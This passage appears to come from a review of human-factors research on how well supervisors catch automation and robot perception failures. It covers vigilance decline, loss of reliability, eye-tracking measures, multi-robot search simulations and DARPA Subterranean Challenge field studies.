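The gauge experiments tested only one kind of automation error, a fault that the computer failed to report (a miss). Automation can also report a fault or object that is not there (a false alarm). Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) compared the two in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*. Their 96 participants monitored several automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%, once under low workload and once under high workload. Participants failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Detection was worse under high workload.

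An object the robot has invented is easier to catch than one it has overlooked, because the robot shows the supervisor where to look. Suppose a robot divides a scene into 1,000 patches and marks 20 as containing survivors. Four of the marks are wrong, and the robot has overlooked four survivors in other patches. If each check takes three seconds, the supervisor can inspect all 20 marked patches, including the four wrong ones, in one minute. Finding the overlooked survivors could take another 49 minutes, because they may be in any of the other 980 patches.

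The prevalence effect adds to the difficulty. Errors make up 20% of the marked patches but only 0.4% of the unmarked ones. Even with time to inspect everything, an ideal observer with d′ = 2 would use a much stricter criterion for the unmarked patches. If all errors were equally serious, this observer would catch about 62% of the invented survivors and only 4% of the overlooked ones. A looser criterion would suit a real rescue better, but it would not shorten the search.

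Foroughi and colleagues also found that detection hardly varied with the reliability of the display. Eye tracking showed that participants divided their attention fairly evenly among the three displays throughout the experiment. Under the model of rational sampling in the previous section, they should have looked more often at the less reliable displays. If the displays were equally busy, a failure on each was equally harmful and failures lasted until someone noticed them, participants should have looked at the 70% display about 2.4 times as often as the 95% display, which is the square root of the ratio between their error rates (30% and 5%).

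The paper attributes the even division to system-wide trust, in which people form one opinion of the whole system and apply it to every part. This could also explain why the less reliable displays showed no clear prevalence effect. A person who used a single criterion for every display would adapt it to the average error rate, which was about 17% if the displays were equally busy. Or participants may never have learned which display was worst. In either case, a supervisor may give a robot with a dirty camera no more attention than the others, unless the interface marks that robot as unreliable.

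Experiments in which people monitor several displays have had conflicting results on whether performance declines over time. In 1963 Jerison asked people to monitor three displays at once, and their performance began to fall from the first signal. Adams and his colleagues used between six and 36 sources in sessions lasting several hours and found little or no decline, although participants did miss signals. A supervisor of many robots might therefore have a steady detection rate that is still too low.

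### Detecting a loss of reliability

A supervisor may need to notice that a robot has become less reliable, as well as catch its individual errors. For example, a camera that slowly goes out of focus may lead to a few more wrong labels without triggering an alert. The errors look like earlier ones but are more frequent.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalysed an experiment in which 60 participants used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches. Participants worked through at least 60 screens to learn how often the aid was right, which was either 75% or 90% of the time. Over the next 100 screens, its reliability either stayed the same or fell by five or 10 percentage points. Participants checked each of the aid's decisions and pressed a "Failure" button when they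 believed its reliability had dropped. Each person completed 12 versions of the task, which also varied in whether the aid's errors were misses or false alarms.

The reanalysis fitted curves for the probability that a participant had pressed the button after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 screens. In these curves, for either starting level, a typical participant has only about a 14% chance of having reported even the 10-point loss after 20 screens, and a more than 90% chance after 100. The table below uses the published coefficients to calculate the chance of a report after 100 screens.

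| Actual loss of reliability | Aid began at 75% | Aid began at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 percentage points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 percentage points | 91% | 94% |

Tan and colleagues summarise each curve by its threshold, the loss at which a participant has a 50% chance of pressing the button. After 100 screens, the threshold was 2.5 points for the aid that began at 75% reliability and 4.6 points for the one that began at 90%. They infer that high initial reliability makes people more likely to dismiss early errors as chance. The thresholds after 20 screens, 18.2 and 15.7 points respectively, are less certain because they are well beyond the largest loss that anyone experienced in the experiment.

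People who began with the 90% aid had a stricter criterion for reporting a loss, but they were also better at telling a real loss from none. With the 75% aid, a typical participant had almost a one in three chance of reporting a loss when nothing had changed, so a lower threshold does not mean that people were better at recognising a loss. Treating these reports as false alarms and the reports of a 5-point loss as hits gives a d′ of about 1.0 for the 75% aid and 1.5 for the 90% aid.

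Chance variation helps to explain this. If errors are independent, an aid that is right 90% of the time makes an average of 10 errors in 100 decisions, with a standard deviation of 3. A drop to 85% adds five errors, or about 1.7 standard deviations. For an aid that starts at 75%, the average is 25 errors and the standard deviation is 4.3, so five more errors add only about 1.2 standard deviations. The same drop is therefore easier to detect when errors were rare to begin with. Even someone who counts every error correctly cannot be certain after 100 decisions that either aid has become worse.

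The participants also inspected every decision, which many robot supervisors do not. A supervisor who checks one recognition in five must wait for 500 recognitions to gather as much evidence as the participants got from 100 decisions. A supervisor who inspects only marked objects may see no evidence that the number of overlooked objects has risen. When checks are infrequent, a running count of confirmed errors would help, because the supervisor would not have to remember the count. Tan and colleagues similarly recommend displays that summarise the aid's past performance and make trends visible early.

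### Eye movements during a supervisory task

If an inattentive supervisor's eyes move differently, an eye tracker might give a warning before the supervisor misses a failure. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 12 volunteers aged 24 to 31, who supervised a simplified autopilot display of altitude, speed, heading and flap position. The values fluctuated slightly all the time, and occasionally the autopilot changed one by a larger amount for three seconds.

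Participants had to notice each large change and compare its direction with that of the previous one. If altitude had gone up and speed then went up, the autopilot was right, but if speed went down, it was wrong. The wait between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds, which let the experimenters separate the effect of a long wait from the effect of time spent on the task. The task took about 90 minutes, with a short break in the middle.

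Participants responded more slowly after longer waits. The fitted difference between the shortest and longest wait was about a quarter of a second. They also moved their eyes less before the next change, with fewer fixations that each lasted slightly longer. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer. The estimated increase in the number of blinks was about 60% from the first of the 10 blocks to the last. Their eyelids also appeared to close slightly, but this result became uncertain when the analysis allowed the trend to differ between people.

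Ficarella and colleagues interpret the first pattern as disengagement from the task and the second as falling vigilance. The evidence for the second interpretation is weaker, because accuracy showed no clear change over the session, with about 90% of recorded answers correct, and responses became slightly faster, if anything. The break may have restored some vigilance. More frequent blinking might also reflect tired eyes rather than a reduced ability to catch errors.

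The analysis also left out trials in which participants gave no answer. The paper reports that these made up about 10% of trials, but the 1,533 responses analysed are only 84% of the 1,824 possible from 12 participants. This omission is serious in a study of supervision because participants who did not notice a change would often have given no answer, so the 90% accuracy mainly describes the changes that people saw. Skinner and colleagues tracked missing answers separately and found that they became more common over time.

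Eye movements predicted whether a participant's next response would be fast or slow only slightly better than guessing, with a best average accuracy of 56% against 50%. The most useful measures were the number of eye movements and the lengths of fixations and blinks in the six seconds before a change. A warning system with 56% accuracy would interrupt attentive supervisors almost as often as inattentive ones.

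## Experiments with simulated robot teams and vehicles

In a simulator, participants can do a task closer to a robot supervisor's real job than watching gauges. They look after several vehicles using camera views and a map, and the experimenter still knows where every target is. However, most of these simulations measured whether people found targets, such as an injured person or an enemy tank, and few measured whether they caught a robot's mistake.

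In many of the simulations below, the robots had no software to recognise targets such as injured people, so supervisors had to find them all in the video. A target that a supervisor missed was therefore not a perception failure by the robot. The results still give some idea of how well people would catch objects that a robot has overlooked, because that requires the same search. They are a poor guide to how well people would catch false objects and wrong labels, because in those cases the robot shows the supervisor what to check.

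### Team size

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University ran a series of simulated searches for disaster victims. Participants sent wheeled robots through a cluttered building, watched their camera feeds and marked each victim on a map. In *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009), participants worked with teams of 4, 8 or 12 robots. Some did the whole job, some only steered the robots to explore as much ground as possible, and some only searched for victims through the cameras of robots that followed set paths.

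People who did the whole job performed better with eight robots than with four, but worse with 12. Their workload rose with every increase in team size. In *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010) used the same three conditions and team sizes and identified steering as the bottleneck. With 12 robots, people who did the whole job found only half as many victims as people who only searched, but explored about as much ground as people who only steered. The paper therefore recommends automating navigation and leaving the search to people.

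In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Lewis and Chien had 60 participants work in pairs, with each pair supervising 24 robots for 25 minutes. Half the pairs set the robots' routes by hand, and the other half had robots that planned their own. Pairs whose robots planned their own routes found an average of 15.9 victims, compared with 12.3 for the other pairs. One reason was that these robots moved almost constantly, while pairs who set routes by hand gave an average of about four robots no instructions.

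However, the pairs with self-steering robots also missed more victims. A victim left a camera's view unmarked an average of 69.7 times per session, compared with 43.1 times when people set the routes. If each of these misses counts as a separate chance, pairs caught about 19% of the victims that came into view with self-steering robots and 22% with manual routes. The share of individual victims found was probably higher, because the same victim could come into view several times. Self-steering was a success in terms of fan-out because two people could keep more robots at work, but the fan-out formula does not count the additional missed victims.

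Participants with self-steering robots also took longer to mark a victim after selecting a robot (31 seconds, compared with 19). They had not chosen the route, so they may have needed more time to work out where the robot was and which way it was facing.

A second supervisor might catch what the first one misses. Pairs in the 24-robot experiment could divide the work as they liked. Eleven pairs shared all the robots, 12 split them into two teams, and the rest had no clear strategy. Pairs who shared the robots found more victims but also missed more. Eight of these 11 pairs had self-steering robots, compared with three of the 12 pairs who split them, so automatic steering, rather than sharing, may explain why they found more victims.

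### Live video and queued images

Live video gets harder to monitor with every added camera. The system can instead store the video and show the supervisor selected pictures to inspect at their own pace. *Scaling Effects for Streaming Videos vs. Static panorama in Multi-Robot Search* (Velagapudi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) compared live video with still panoramas for teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots. People found as many victims with panoramas as with live video but located them less accurately. The panoramas came from a limited number of places, so the supervisor never saw most of what the cameras had recorded.

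In *Scalable Target Detection for Large Robot Teams*, Wang, Kolling and colleagues describe the image queue, a display that selects pictures from all the robots' video. It first shows the picture with the most floor that the supervisor has not yet seen. In tests, after 15 minutes of exploration, the first 10 pictures showed 70% of the area the robots had covered, and the first 100 showed 90%. With 12 robots, those 100 pictures replace three hours of video.

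In the accompanying experiment, participants made fewer errors and had a lower workload with the queue than with live video. On average, they explored a fifth of the building and found 8.8 of its 100 victims. The experimenters had spread the victims evenly, so about 20 were in the explored part, and participants found a little under half of those.

In *Asynchronous Control with ATR for Large Robot Teams*, Brooks, Scerri and colleagues added software that looked for victims by skin and clothing colour. Thirty participants each supervised 12 robots for 15 minutes with live video and 15 minutes with the queue. With live video, they found an average of 9.0 victims and missed 8.7 that had appeared on camera, a detection rate of 51%. With the queue, they found 8.7 and missed 7.2, a rate of 55%. The drop in misses was statistically significant, but the detection rate changed little because fewer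 victims appeared on camera with the queue.

The experiment also tested false objects. The colour software was unrealistically accurate on simulated pictures, so the experimenters added errors. If the software gave a picture less than a 30% chance of showing a victim, it had a 20% chance of drawing a box at a random place. One group of participants saw the boxes, and another used the queue without them.

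The group with boxes made 53% more wrong marks and reported a higher workload. The boxes could require a lot of checking. For example, if 10 of 100 pictures show a victim and the software boxes all 10, it will also box about 18 of the other 90. Nearly two-thirds of the boxes are then false, even though the software is right about most of the pictures.

The increase in wrong marks reflects both acceptance of the software's false boxes and confusion about which victims were new. A mark counted as wrong if it was in a place without a victim or if it was a second mark on a victim the participant had already found. Brooks and colleagues observed that people with boxes often marked the same victim two or three times when the queue showed that victim again.

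The queue also makes overlooked victims harder to find. Its priority score is the software's estimate of the chance that a picture shows a victim, multiplied by a score for new floor. The estimate ranges from 0.1 to 1. If the software fails to recognise a victim and gives the picture the lowest estimate, that picture needs ten times the floor score of one with the highest estimate to rank equally. Supervisors with limited time may never see the pictures in which the software has failed silently.

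Queued pictures suit a search for people who cannot move, because a victim will still be there a few minutes later. They would be much less useful to someone supervising a moving vehicle, since the vehicle may hit an object it failed to detect before the supervisor sees the picture.

### Unreliable advice about a team of robots

When software helps manage several robots, its mistakes can change what a supervisor has time to look at. Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes studied this with RoboLeader, a software agent that coordinates a team of robots and recommends changes to their plans as a mission develops. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Chen, Barnes and Kenny asked people to manage four ground robots with RoboLeader's help. They set the reliability of its recommendations at 60% or 90% and made its errors either mainly false alarms or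 mainly misses.

The type of error affected finding targets, editing routes and keeping track of the situation, which all depend on looking around the display. False alarms give the supervisor more alerts to check, while misses mean the supervisor has to search where there are no alerts.

Both jobs take attention from the cameras, so poor route advice can make operators miss more of the targets that the software was never meant to find. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon concluded from 20 studies that aids less than about 70% reliable were worse than no aid, a threshold that RoboLeader at 60% reliability does not meet.

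Participants with higher spatial ability, which includes picturing how positions and directions fit together, did better at finding targets and editing routes. Chen and colleagues also asked participants to rate their own attentional control, meaning how well they could focus and shift their attention. Attentional control made more difference to performance on secondary tasks, such as answering messages and monitoring gauges, than on the main ones. A selection test based only on finding targets could therefore miss differences in how people handle the rest of the job.

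### Threat warnings and tank labels

A supervisor may become less reliable over time, which short simulations of team size cannot show. In *Target Acquisition with UAVS* (Gunn, Nelson and colleagues, 2002), participants watched for threats to an unmanned aircraft and had to find the target by hand after each detection. They detected more threats with a sensory display, in which people judge how a signal looks instead of working out what it means. In a 2005 experiment by Gunn and colleagues, participants became worse at detecting threat warnings during a watch of about 32 minutes. These warnings were genuine, so the experiment measured missed alerts rather than missed silent failures.

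The unmanned aircraft study mentioned earlier, which tested resource theory, came closer to supervision of a robot's perception. Each of its 131 participants, all university students, supervised four simulated aircraft for two hours. As the aircraft passed their targets, software analysed the pictures. In one task, it suggested how many green diamonds there were among other shapes. In another, it marked tanks as enemies and recommended whether to fire, and the participant had to accept or reverse that recommendation.

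In the tank task, the software sometimes mislabeled a friendly tank as an enemy or left an enemy unmarked. The two kinds of tank differed only slightly in dimensions and gun length. The software's recommendations were right 60% of the time for one group of participants and 86.7% for the other. Each task had 60 pictures, so the first group had about 24 wrong recommendations to catch per task and the second group had about eight.

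For participants with the less reliable software, accuracy on the tanks stayed fairly stable for 45 minutes, declined over the next hour and recovered sharply in the final 15 minutes. At its lowest, it was about two standard deviations below its starting level. The decline was smaller with the more reliable software. Accuracy in counting diamonds dipped at times during the first hour but was mostly back to its starting level in the second.

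At first, participants accepted more of the software's recommendations about tanks than its reliability justified, but they increasingly rejected them and by the end accepted too few. Their accuracy does not prove that they became worse at catching the software's errors, because it also counts correct recommendations that they accepted.

Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations and 40 are wrong. Early on, a person catches 30 of the 40 errors and accepts 55 of the 60 correct recommendations, for an accuracy of 85%. Later, the person still catches 30 errors but accepts only 45 correct recommendations, so accuracy falls to 75%. The detection rate is 75% both times, and the 10 additional mistakes are all false alarms.

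In the real data, accuracy and acceptance did not fall together, so false alarms alone may not explain the decline. Separate detection and false alarm rates would settle the question, but each person saw only seven to nine tank pictures in 15 minutes. With the more reliable software, about one of those pictures came with a wrong recommendation, which is too few to measure a person's detection rate.

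Participants also left more pictures unopened after the first 45 minutes. Those who reported more distress at the end tended to leave more unopened in the second hour, while personality traits did not predict performance. An operator may therefore miss an error by never opening the picture, and a measure of accuracy on completed tasks would not show such misses.

### Four hours with little to do

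Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, tested people under a much lower workload as they supervised four unmanned vehicles for four hours. The vehicles planned their own routes, and people set search areas, identified targets and approved attacks. There were only four targets to find, and participants did not know that one became detectable at the start of each hour. Because of software faults, only 30 of the 39 participants had usable data.

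The participants sat in groups of three, each with a separate mission. They had internet access, magazines and snacks, and could use their phones. Cameras recorded where they looked. They spent an average of 34% of the time attending only to the simulation and 22% watching it while doing something else, such as eating. They ignored it for the remaining 44%. The share of undivided attention fell during the first three hours and then levelled off.

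Boredom also led people to make work for themselves. They needed to use the controls for less than 2% of the four hours, or about four and a half minutes, but used them for 11%, mostly to add searches and revise plans. People who were more active found and destroyed targets sooner, but their vehicles were worse at following targets already found, because the interventions disrupted the automatic planner.

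The eight best performers divided their attention differently. The winner, a 19-year-old student, gave the simulation her undivided attention 75% of the time and hardly spoke. The runner-up spent about two hours in a political debate with another participant but looked back at his screen around 42 times an hour. Three of the eight gave the simulation less undivided attention than the average participant. Hart concludes that distraction need not harm performance if people return their attention to the task often enough.

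That conclusion makes sense for slow events. Looking back 42 times an hour means once every 86 seconds on average, and a vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, so little could change between looks. Someone who looked back that often would still miss most perception failures that were visible for only a few seconds. The evidence for the strategy also comes from a few people whom Hart chose after seeing the scores. Across all participants, undivided attention correlated only modestly with performance (0.37), just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

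In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tried to encourage the runner-up's habit with chimes. Nine students each completed two four-hour sessions, one with chimes that became more and less frequent in a cycle and one without. They supervised four vehicles and searched for six targets. The chimes did not improve performance, and some participants found them confusing because they were already paying attention to the screen.

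These students ignored the simulation only 12% of the time, compared with 44% in the earlier experiment. They had low average scores on a test of proneness to boredom and received more money per session. Because they were so attentive, the experiment could not show much about whether chimes help people whose attention drifts. Mkrtchyan and colleagues point to the most distracted participant, who scored above average in the session with chimes and below average in the one without. His result is weak evidence either way, because his own score was lower with the chimes and that session was his first.

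Neither experiment measured how well people catch perception failures. The closest event was the loss of a target, when a vehicle could not find it again at its last known position or where the system expected it to be. Hart's participants lost an average of 0.9 targets each, but a target could be lost without any recognition error because the planner sent a vehicle back too late.

### Hazards in a simulated automated car

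The driver of a partially automated car supervises one vehicle and may have only a second or two to react. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton report in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) that people detected fewer road hazards and responded more slowly as a 40-minute simulated drive went on. Participants also found the monitoring demanding and stressful. They were watching for hazards that an automated car might not recognise, so the task was similar to catching objects that a robot has missed.

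McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, reviewed 20 papers on attention during partially automated driving, including this one, which they list as having 22 participants and 15 critical events. They excluded experiments that gave drivers a second task or allowed one. In the papers they reviewed, drivers generally responded more slowly in automated than in manual driving. In one experiment, a parked van suddenly pulled out in front of the car, and people reacted sooner if they had been driving manually. In a test on a real highway, drivers responded more slowly to a vibration when the car was partially automated, and more slowly still in the second half of the drive.

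Of the 14 papers that used critical events, nine included only one event per participant. A single event can show whether people respond more slowly after automated driving than after manual driving, but not how one driver's detection declines from minute to minute.

More frequent events create a different problem, because they give drivers far more to keep them alert and far more reason to expect a hazard than a real road does. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of road data in which a partially automated car needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or every two and a half to four hours at 60 miles an hour. Fifteen hazards in 40 minutes is roughly 60 to 90 times as often.

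The review attributes the decline to underload but finds no agreement on whether the cause is mind wandering or fatigue from having too little to do. Many measures cannot distinguish between the two. Heart rate may be an exception. It tends to rise when people's minds wander, but it has fallen in several experiments on automated driving, which would favour fatigue as the explanation. The review calls for further tests.

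### Why some studies found a decline

The table compares the studies. Only those using the colour detector, RoboLeader, or the tank and diamond tasks had software whose mistakes people could catch.

| Study | People, machines and time | What people had to catch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks and colleagues | 30 people, 12 robots each, 15 minutes per display | Victims on camera; one group also saw false boxes on about 20% of pictures unlikely to show a victim | Detected 51% of victims with live video and 55% with the queue |
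| Wang and colleagues, 24 robots | 30 pairs, 24 robots per pair, 25 minutes | Victims on camera | Caught about 19% of appearances with self-steering robots and 22% with manual routes |
| Chen and colleagues | Four robots | Targets, and advice that was wrong 10% or 40% of the time | Type of error affected target detection and route editing |
| Gunn's 2005 experiment | Unmanned aircraft, 32 minutes | Genuine threat warnings | Detection fell |
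| Tank and diamond tasks | 131 people, four aircraft each, two hours | Software recommendations, 13% or 40% of them wrong | Accuracy on tanks fell after 45 minutes or more, then recovered; diamonds showed little lasting change |
| Hart | 30 people, four vehicles each, four hours | Four targets | Undivided attention averaged 34% and fell for three hours |
| Mkrtchyan and colleagues | Nine people, four vehicles each, two four-hour sessions | Six targets | Undivided attention averaged 64%; chimes did not help |
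| *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* | 22 people, one car each, 40 minutes | Road hazards | Detection fell steeply and responses slowed |

The number of events explains part of the disagreement. Hart's experiment had 30 participants and one new target an hour, so it gave only 30 chances for detection each hour. Suppose detection fell from 80% in the first hour to 60% in the last. If the results were independent, that difference would be only about 1.7 standard errors, and researchers could easily mistake it for random variation. The driving experiment had 22 drivers and 15 hazards in 40 minutes, which gave about 80 chances every 10 minutes, and the same drop would be about 2.8 standard errors. A decline was therefore much more likely to show up in the driving experiment, even though it lasted only a sixth as long.

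If the events in a vigilance test come too often, they can prevent the decline in vigilance that the test is meant to measure. McWilliams and Ward suggest this as a reason why drivers who had to respond to one of two sounds did not consistently respond more slowly over time. Having to respond may have kept them alert. In two other experiments, people looked out for a particular billboard or for red cars, and their responses did not slow significantly, although other measures in the same experiments suggested falling vigilance. A driver's performance on an added task can therefore be a poor guide to whether that driver would notice a failure of the car.

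Difficulty seems to matter too. Accuracy fell for tanks that looked almost alike but fell much less for diamonds among other shapes, although the same people did both tasks in the same session. Resource theory predicts this pattern but does not easily explain why the decline for tanks began so late, since detection in classic vigilance tasks falls mostly in the first half hour. The aircraft study attributes the delay to a light workload that used up attention slowly. Another possibility is that switching between seven kinds of task delayed boredom.

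People may also stay alert longer when they can act on what they detect. In 2007, Parsons and colleagues repeated the threat-warning task but let participants destroy the threats they detected with the mouse, and the decline disappeared. Most supervisors who accept or reject a robot's labels see no such immediate result, and a correct rejection may look the same on the screen as a mistaken one.

The timing of measurements can also hide a decline. In the aircraft study, participants' accuracy on the tanks was slightly higher in the last 15 minutes than in the first 15, so comparing only those two periods would have missed the decline in between. Participants could see on the map that their vehicles were nearing the end of their routes, which may have encouraged a final effort.

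## Studies with physical robots, alerts and requests for help

Physical robots face problems that simulations mostly leave out, such as fog, slippery rock and unreliable radio links. Experiments with physical robots are also expensive, so a study may have only two expert supervisors or a dozen students. Some researchers film real robots and have participants supervise them from the recordings.

### Search missions underground

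DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the Subterranean Challenge to speed up work on robots that can explore tunnels, caves and underground stations. The robots looked for objects such as backpacks, ropes, mobile phones and mannequins that represented survivors. In the final, in September 2021, each team had an hour to search a course with 40 objects, and only one person per team could supervise the robots. A team scored a point for each report that gave the right type of object and a location within five metres of its true position. Each team could submit at most 45 reports, so supervisors had good reason to check the robots' detections before submitting them.

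Team MARBLE, from the University of Colorado Boulder, came third with two wheeled and two four-legged robots. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports that software on each robot searched the camera images and sent a detection to the supervisor only after finding the object in several frames. The supervisor reviewed each detection and could correct its label or position. The team submitted 34 reports and scored 18 points. Eleven reports gave a position that was too far off, and five named a type of object that was not nearby. Ten of the 11 misplaced objects were phones or cubes, whose radio signals show that they are present but give only a rough position.

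The supervisor caught five silent failures, objects that the robots' software had missed, and this raised the score from 13 to 18. The supervisor spotted four of the objects in live video and the fifth in stored pictures during the last five minutes, despite seeing only compressed versions of images that the software had at full resolution. The team had not originally planned to send live video and added it by changing settings.

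The supervisor's detection rate for objects the software missed is unknown, because Biggie and colleagues do not count the objects that both overlooked. The team did not score 22 of the 40 objects, but some of those never came into a camera's view.

After launching the robots, the supervisor took manual control five times, for about 18 minutes in total. Two of these interventions, driving one robot through a narrow cave passage and another through thick fog, opened up areas that yielded eight points. A third, on a staircase, failed because the radio link kept dropping, and the other two were precautions against robots leaving the course. The drive through the fog took ten minutes, which Biggie and colleagues say the supervisor could spare only because the other robots were working on their own.

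### Sixteen missions with and without steering

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) measured what a supervisor adds to the system of another finalist, Team CSIRO Data61, which had tied for the top score. The study covers 16 missions, but four were earlier cave runs with no autonomous runs to compare them with. The comparison uses the other 12, which were half-hour missions at a test site in Brisbane, each with 16 objects and three or four robots.

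Two expert operators took part, each with about 100 earlier runs. On each course, the operator first ran a mission with full control of the robots and then watched them search the same course autonomously. In the autonomous missions, the operator still had to confirm the robots' detections but could not steer the robots or correct a label or position. Confirmation was needed because the software used a low threshold and produced many false detections. The study therefore compares two ways of using a supervisor and does not test what would happen without one.

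| Course and operator | Objects found with operator control | Objects found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |
| Total, of 96 | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues report a total of 81 objects for the autonomous missions, which matches their mission records only if it includes two that the operator confirmed after time ran out. One pair of missions accounts for most of the difference between the totals with and without operator control. On the second course, an added obstacle left a narrow passage. One robot got through but did not continue, because its software generated no new task. The operator thought a couple of waypoints or a little manual driving would have solved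 the problem. In the other five pairs, the teams found 76 of 80 objects with operator control and 72 without it.

Only a few remarks in the interviews concern perception. In one autonomous mission, the operator noticed that an object the software had missed was visible in another picture. In a mission with full control, an operator had to search around an inaccurate detection on the map to find the object's true position, and believed that the robots could not have scored that point alone. In two similar cases from the cave runs, the operator identified an object by inspecting the map. People can catch such failures, but these cases are too few to estimate a detection rate.

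Operators were also slower to handle detections when they steered the robots. With full control, they took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection and another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds and 31 seconds in the autonomous missions. Part of the difference may be due to the order of the missions, since the operators had already seen the same objects on the same course. On one course, the robots found all 16 objects four minutes sooner without the operator's control than with it.

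Intervention sometimes did harm. One operator recalled an earlier cave run in which the operators distrusted the robots, took control and rolled them over, damaging the hardware. The other said that a bad mood had made him want to intervene more. After watching the autonomous missions, both operators trusted the robots more and planned to intervene less. This was reasonable given how well the robots navigated, but the operators could become complacent if they also started to trust the object detectors, which still produced many false detections.

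### Camera views and interruptions

A supervisor can catch an error only if the camera shows it. In *Active Telepresence Assistance for Supervisory Control*, Valiton, Baez and colleagues tested whether software that controls the camera helps people detect errors. Fourteen participants supervised a humanoid nursing robot as it sorted five cups, stacking some and putting the others in a bin. The robot had one camera on its head and another on its free hand. Before each action, the robot waited for the participant to approve or reject it.

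The experimenters inserted 11 to 15 errors into each trial. In some errors, the gripper was misaligned with the cup, as if the robot had misjudged the cup's position. In others, the robot picked up the wrong cup or was about to put one in the wrong place. Participants also answered arithmetic questions aloud as a second task.

Participants decided faster when software aimed the hand camera for them, but their accuracy did not change significantly. When the software also chose which camera to show, they became less confident in their judgements. Most used the hand camera to check whether the gripper was aligned, but they differed in how they checked for cups in the wrong order. An interface that chooses the view may therefore need to let people override its choice.

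The study had only 14 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest difference in accuracy. The robot also paused before every action and made many errors, so participants knew when to look and had good reason to expect errors. The results are more relevant to people who check a robot's actions one by one than to people who watch several robots for an occasional failure.

In *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, Dahiya, Cai and colleagues (2023) studied the second kind of job. They filmed small wheeled robots driving around a building, and 39 participants watched the recordings from either four or nine robots. Now and then a robot stopped, drove in circles or turned from side to side on the spot. Participants had to report these faults, each of which lasted at least 20 seconds.

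In one condition, participants only watched. In another, the system interrupted them with questions about a robot that might have a fault, and in a third, they had to copy out a message to a colleague. With four robots, most participants reported more than 70% of the faults. The share was lower with nine robots. Interruptions did not significantly change the share, but they raised participants' workload, especially when they were unrelated to the robots.

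These results are weak evidence of how interruptions would affect safety. If a fault began during an interruption, response time was measured only from when the participant returned to the video. Someone who spent 20 seconds typing a message and reported a fault five seconds later would have a recorded response time of five seconds, even if the robot had been stuck for 25. Faults were also very common. Each robot was in trouble for about 30% of the recorded time, so with nine robots and nobody reporting faults, two or three would be in trouble at any moment. The faults were also visible in the robot's movement, unlike most wrong labels.

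### Expertise and gaze

A supervisor must notice when a robot is in trouble and also judge whether to intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2025) compared 11 novices, 11 people with intermediate experience and five experts. The study used a simulator with the same navigation software as the CSIRO team's real robots. Each participant watched a robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint. The experimenters then ran the simulation forward to see how much ground the robot covered as a result.

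Novices intervened earlier than intermediate and expert participants, typically when the robot stopped or came close to a wall. Experts gave the robot more time to free itself and placed waypoints that led it away from the obstacle. After novices intervened, the robot did not cover significantly more area than it did alone, while intermediate and expert interventions led to clear gains. Confidence did not reliably indicate skill. On a scale from 1 to 10, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 on average, experts at 6.8 and the intermediate group at 4.2, although eight of the 27 participants did not give complete ratings.

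The robot's mistake in the third tunnel came closest to a silent failure. Near the end of the mission, the robot kept moving but went back into a long tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. The simulation stopped at the first intervention, so anyone who had stepped in earlier over a minor delay never saw the mistake. In the third tunnel, the robot covered more ground alone than with human help.

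People may miss some failures because of where they look. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) presents a tool that tracks a supervisor's eyes, replays moments when the person looked from one robot to another and asks why. A language model then groups the answers into patterns for the person to confirm. The tool is meant to give designers a profile of what attracts each supervisor's attention. Twelve novices tried it, each watching eight minutes of recorded video from two robots doing household tasks or searching a hallway.

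The paper measures how strongly an activity attracts attention by dividing the activity's share of looks at a robot by its share of the robot's time. If a robot handles objects for 20% of the time but attracts 30% of the looks while doing so, the score is 1.5. Handling objects scored above 1, while driving and standing idle scored below 1. One participant reported getting bored when a robot was stuck and paying attention again when it seemed to have discovered something new. This habit would be harmful in a supervisor because a stuck robot often needs help.

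People who watched the same type of scene agreed much more about which actions attracted their attention than the whole group did. The scene may therefore matter as much as personal habits, which would make a single profile for each supervisor less useful. Participants also had to talk to the robots as they watched, which may have changed where they looked. Their explanations are uncertain too, because one participant could not tell whether the replay brought back a real memory or created a false one. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether people caught failures, so a low score shows only that people looked at a robot less often than expected.

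### How a robot decides to ask for help

Alerts can direct a supervisor's attention to a robot that is easy to overlook. One of the CSIRO operators complained that he could not tell when a robot had a motor fault until he next looked at it and saw that it had not moved, although simple software could have alerted him to the fault.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* uses two rules of this kind as a baseline. The robot sends an alert if it has moved less than 4 centimetres in more than 12 seconds, or if the area it has explored has not grown for 10 seconds. These rules are easy to understand, but they react to every pause, including those the robot would soon have ended by itself. Stricter rules would produce fewer needless requests but leave the robot stuck for longer before it asked for help.

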